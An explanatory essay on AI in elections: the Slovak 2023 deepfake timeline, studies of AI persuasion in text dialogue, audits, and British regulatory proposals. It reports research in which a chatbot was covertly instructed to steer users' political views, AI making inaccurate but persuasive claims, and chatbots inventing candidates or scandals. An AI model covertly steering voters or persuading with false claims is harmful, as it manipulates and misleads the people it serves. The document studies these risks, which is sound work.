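Deadlines within an election period raise a different timing problem, because a false post can spread widely before the platform has to remove it. Suppose a post's views double every 30 minutes and the platform has three hours to remove it after a report. A post with 1,000 views when reported would double six times and have 64,000 views by the deadline. If officials sent the report an hour later, it would have 256,000 by the new deadline.

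Most posts don't keep doubling steadily, because they run out of new viewers. But the assumption still gives a reason to slow a reported post at once instead of only racing to delete it. If the platform stopped recommending the post and views then doubled every hour, they would grow eightfold in three hours instead of 64-fold. The platform would also have time to check whether the post was false, which matters because the posts that the Kerala police wanted removed showed a genuine letter.

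Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023 offers a real timeline. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reconstructed the spread of a fake recording in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with the journalist Monika Tódová. It consisted of still pictures, poor sound and subtitles. All of the following happened on 28 September, during the two-day silence period before the vote:

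- After 10 a.m.: someone created the video file, judging by its metadata.
- 12:05 p.m.: Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwarded it to his Telegram channel from a hidden private account.
- About 3 p.m.: Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook, where his posts drew about 50,000 views.
- About 4 p.m.: the police published a warning about AI-made fakes.
- Shortly before 10 p.m.: fact-checkers at the news agency AFP published their finding that the recording was not authentic, and Facebook labelled it false that day.

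A three-hour takedown deadline starting at the police warning would have expired at about 7 p.m., three hours before the fact-check appeared, so Facebook would have had to decide without it. Slovakia's media regulator alerted Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, which blocked or deleted copies, but the video was still on Telegram when Kőváry Sólymos published her article in November.

The silence period probably helped the forger. Slovak law stops the media from discussing election developments just before a vote, and *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) argues that this timing amplified the clip. Both victims quickly denied that it was real, but the rule limited how far news outlets could carry the story. It did not stop Harabin or Marček from sharing the fake. Nor did it stop Russia's foreign intelligence service from accusing the United States that same day of manipulating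 the election in Šimečka's favour. Slovak officials could not prove a link between the clip and the accusation.

Voters could understand the Slovak clip without a journalist's explanation, unlike the files leaked from Macron's campaign during the French silence period of 2017. A silence period that covers deepfakes should therefore let the person depicted, the election authority and the press rebut a specific fake, even when all other campaigning has stopped.

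Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, won the election. *How to Deepfake an Election*, a 2023 article in The Dial, stated that the fake had "swung" the election, but De Nadal and Jančárik doubt this. Distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters, so the polls probably understated his support. Pro-Kremlin outlets had been active for more than a decade, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and over half already believed claims about election manipulation.

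Much of the surprise came from exit polls that put Šimečka ahead. Exit polls question people after they have voted, so they should already reflect any votes the clip changed. The gap between the exit polls and the result is therefore evidence of bad polling, not of the clip's influence. Fico's party also won by about five percentage points, or nearly 150,000 votes. If each of the roughly 100,000 recorded views came from a different voter, about three-quarters of those voters would have had to switch from Šimečka's party to Fico's to produce that margin. But the view count leaves out chain emails and private messages, so it cannot settle whether the clip changed the result. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the recording did have an effect, by bringing disenchanted voters to the polls, but describes its own analysis as speculative.

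### Persuasion without a fake

Deepfake rules do not apply to a chatbot that argues with a voter openly and in its own words. The Munich accord does not cover text.

AI is very good at persuading people in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI model or a human who tried to persuade them. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity.

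The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a debater's message length and writing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up. A rule that leaves voters to judge accuracy for themselves will therefore fail, and whoever builds or deploys the chatbot has to be responsible for its accuracy. Labels are not a substitute, because the researchers note that earlier studies have not found that marking a message as AI-made makes it less persuasive.

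But participants in these experiments were paid to talk about politics. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a custom assistant, and after four weeks divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's view on universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

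Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about one percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero on that question alone. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The hidden approach failed partly because the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and conversation prompts to the app, 40% of users in that group never saw a mention of the payment. Political use of ordinary chatbots is also limited. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, which show that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude and requests for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%.

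The two studies are compatible. A company that secretly instructs its chatbot to favour a policy will probably change few minds, though Velez and colleagues warn that a small effect could matter in a close election. They changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company that trained the model itself to persuade might change more minds. But a campaign that gets voters into a long conversation can move them a lot. A campaign's own bot texting voters is therefore a bigger risk than the general assistant on their phones. Companies that sell models to campaigns can control this use, and OpenAI already prohibits "scaled campaign messaging".

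Time limits suit persuasive chatbots better than deepfakes, because the chatbots' effect on voters fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues re-surveyed participants five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. A bot that talks to voters in the last week would influence the vote far more than one that talks to them months earlier, so restrictions in the final weeks would address most of the risk. Providers could, for instance, cap the length of a campaign bot's messages. That might remove AI's edge over human canvassers, but it would also give voters less information.

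The duty to treat campaigns equally should apply all year. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that build persuasive models could tilt contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A provider that lets one campaign use its model to write leaflets or talk to voters should therefore let every lawful campaign do so on the same terms, much as India's ruling party must share helipads. Auditors could check this by making identical requests on behalf of different parties.

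### Permanent duties with an election layer

The most workable arrangement would make duties permanent if they depend on how a product is built, and temporary if they depend on facts that exist only near a vote, such as the names of candidates.

| Product | All year | Added in the election period |
|---|---|---|
| Image and voice generators | Mark output, trace abuse, refuse deceptive fakes of real people | Add all candidates to the block list once nominations close |
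| Chatbots | No hidden political steering, equal terms for campaigns | Official dates and polling places, limits on campaign bots |
| Platforms | Labels, advertising records, a channel for reports | A local team, slower spread for reported posts |

India's year-round IT Rules already impose some of the permanent duties, since they require traceable metadata as well as labels, IANS reported. Strict duties could lead companies to withdraw, as Google did from political advertising in Brazil. Full Fact notes that some large firms did the same in Canada. A chatbot provider could avoid a duty of accuracy by refusing every question about an election, so the rules should at least require it to send voters to the official source.

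Independent audits, which the Brennan Center wanted for any future accord, would increase the pressure that publicity puts on AI providers. A test by the think tank Demos suggests that a basic audit can require few resources. On a single day before the 2026 Scottish election, Demos put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and Replika, according to the Local Government Lawyer. Some answers gave the wrong election date, and others invented a candidate or an expenses scandal. Such errors matter more as more people use these tools. Election Analysis' *From chatbots to the ballotbox* cites a study in which 13% of eligible voters had used conversational AI to find information relevant to their vote.

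Hidden persuasion is harder to audit. Velez and colleagues think outsiders could catch it by repeating the same prompts and watching for more political answers, since the steering has to appear in what the chatbot writes. But their own chatbot argued against whatever each user already believed, so an auditor with a new account might see nothing unusual. Audits would therefore need test accounts with established opinions and months of use.

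Shared incident reports would help because no single company can trace a fake from its creation through its spread. In Slovakia, experts could not tell how the recording was made. If the forger had used a hosted service that keeps records, as ElevenLabs does, the provider could perhaps have identified the clip and the account within hours, but only if someone had sent it the file. Full Fact wants Britain to adopt a public protocol on the Canadian model that names who decides whether to warn voters about a serious incident, sets the threshold for a warning, and keeps the decision independent of ministers. In January 2025 a minister said there were no plans for one, citing existing procedures that the government has not published.

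### The British proposals

In May 2024, weeks before a general election, charities and public figures including Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales wrote to British parties asking them to agree on guidelines for using AI. Darren Hughes, who signed the letter, described it in the Electoral Reform Society's *Four steps to protect our elections from AI interference*. Such guidelines suit a conduct code, because a party can make promises about uses of AI, such as chatbots and targeted messages, that no deepfake law covers. But a party code can't bind anonymous accounts, which drew most of the views of AI-made content in Assam.

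In July 2025 the government proposed a broader campaign code to stop campaigns from intentionally misleading the public, but left it out of the Representation of the People Bill as introduced. In a briefing on political advertising, Full Fact criticises the proposal for its unclear scope and lack of independent oversight. It wants a mandatory code that covers AI content, and a committee of regulators that can rule quickly during campaigns. In its *Briefing* (2026), the Jo Cox Foundation also asks for conduct standards for parties and a code of practice for social media platforms. The bill had reached the House of Lords by September, according to UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026).

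Existing law leaves a gap. In 2025 a deepfake showed George Freeman, a Conservative MP, defecting to the rival party Reform UK. He went to the police, but the video reportedly did not meet the test for a crime, according to a Full Fact briefing on deepfakes. The main offence, which dates from 1983, covers false statements about a candidate's character or conduct made to affect an election. A committee of regulators that could order a correction would have helped Freeman more than a prosecution.

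Britain's Electoral Commission is developing a system to alert candidates to serious deepfakes within three hours of posting, as Ball (2026) reports in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*. The plan needs no new offence. The model case is a fake video from Ireland's 2025 presidential election, which showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing and urged her supporters not to vote, though she still won. Vijay Rangarajan, the Commission's chief executive, calls the approach "perpetrator neutral", because finding the culprit usually takes weeks or months and the candidate needs to answer the same day.

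In a pilot before the May 2026 local elections, software scanned about three million posts and flagged 147. Human reviewers judged ten seriously misleading and referred those to platforms or the police. The Electoral Commission can ask a platform to remove a post but cannot order it to.

*Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates* (Lepper, 2026) reports a Demos poll in which 30% of voters said they had seen AI-made content about a candidate or politician before the same elections. Ten is a small number beside that, but the two figures measure different things, since the poll also counted jokes, harmless clips and content that people wrongly took for AI. The pilot's figures also leave out any fakes that the software missed. To estimate those, reviewers would have to check a random sample of the posts it did not flag.

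An alert restricts nobody's speech, so sending one by mistake does far less damage than mistakenly ordering a removal. But an alert only lets the candidate start replying. On the doubling assumption used earlier, a post would have grown 64-fold by the three-hour mark, and the candidate would still have to reach the people who saw it. The alert would work better if platforms agreed in advance to slow the post's spread and attach the candidate's denial as soon as the Commission sent it.

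The system also can't help when a platform itself favours one side. Rangarajan said the Commission believes it has detected signs of "algorithmic bias" in social media campaigns, meaning that a platform's recommendations promote one political viewpoint and suppress another. He did not name the platform and said British law currently offers no remedy.
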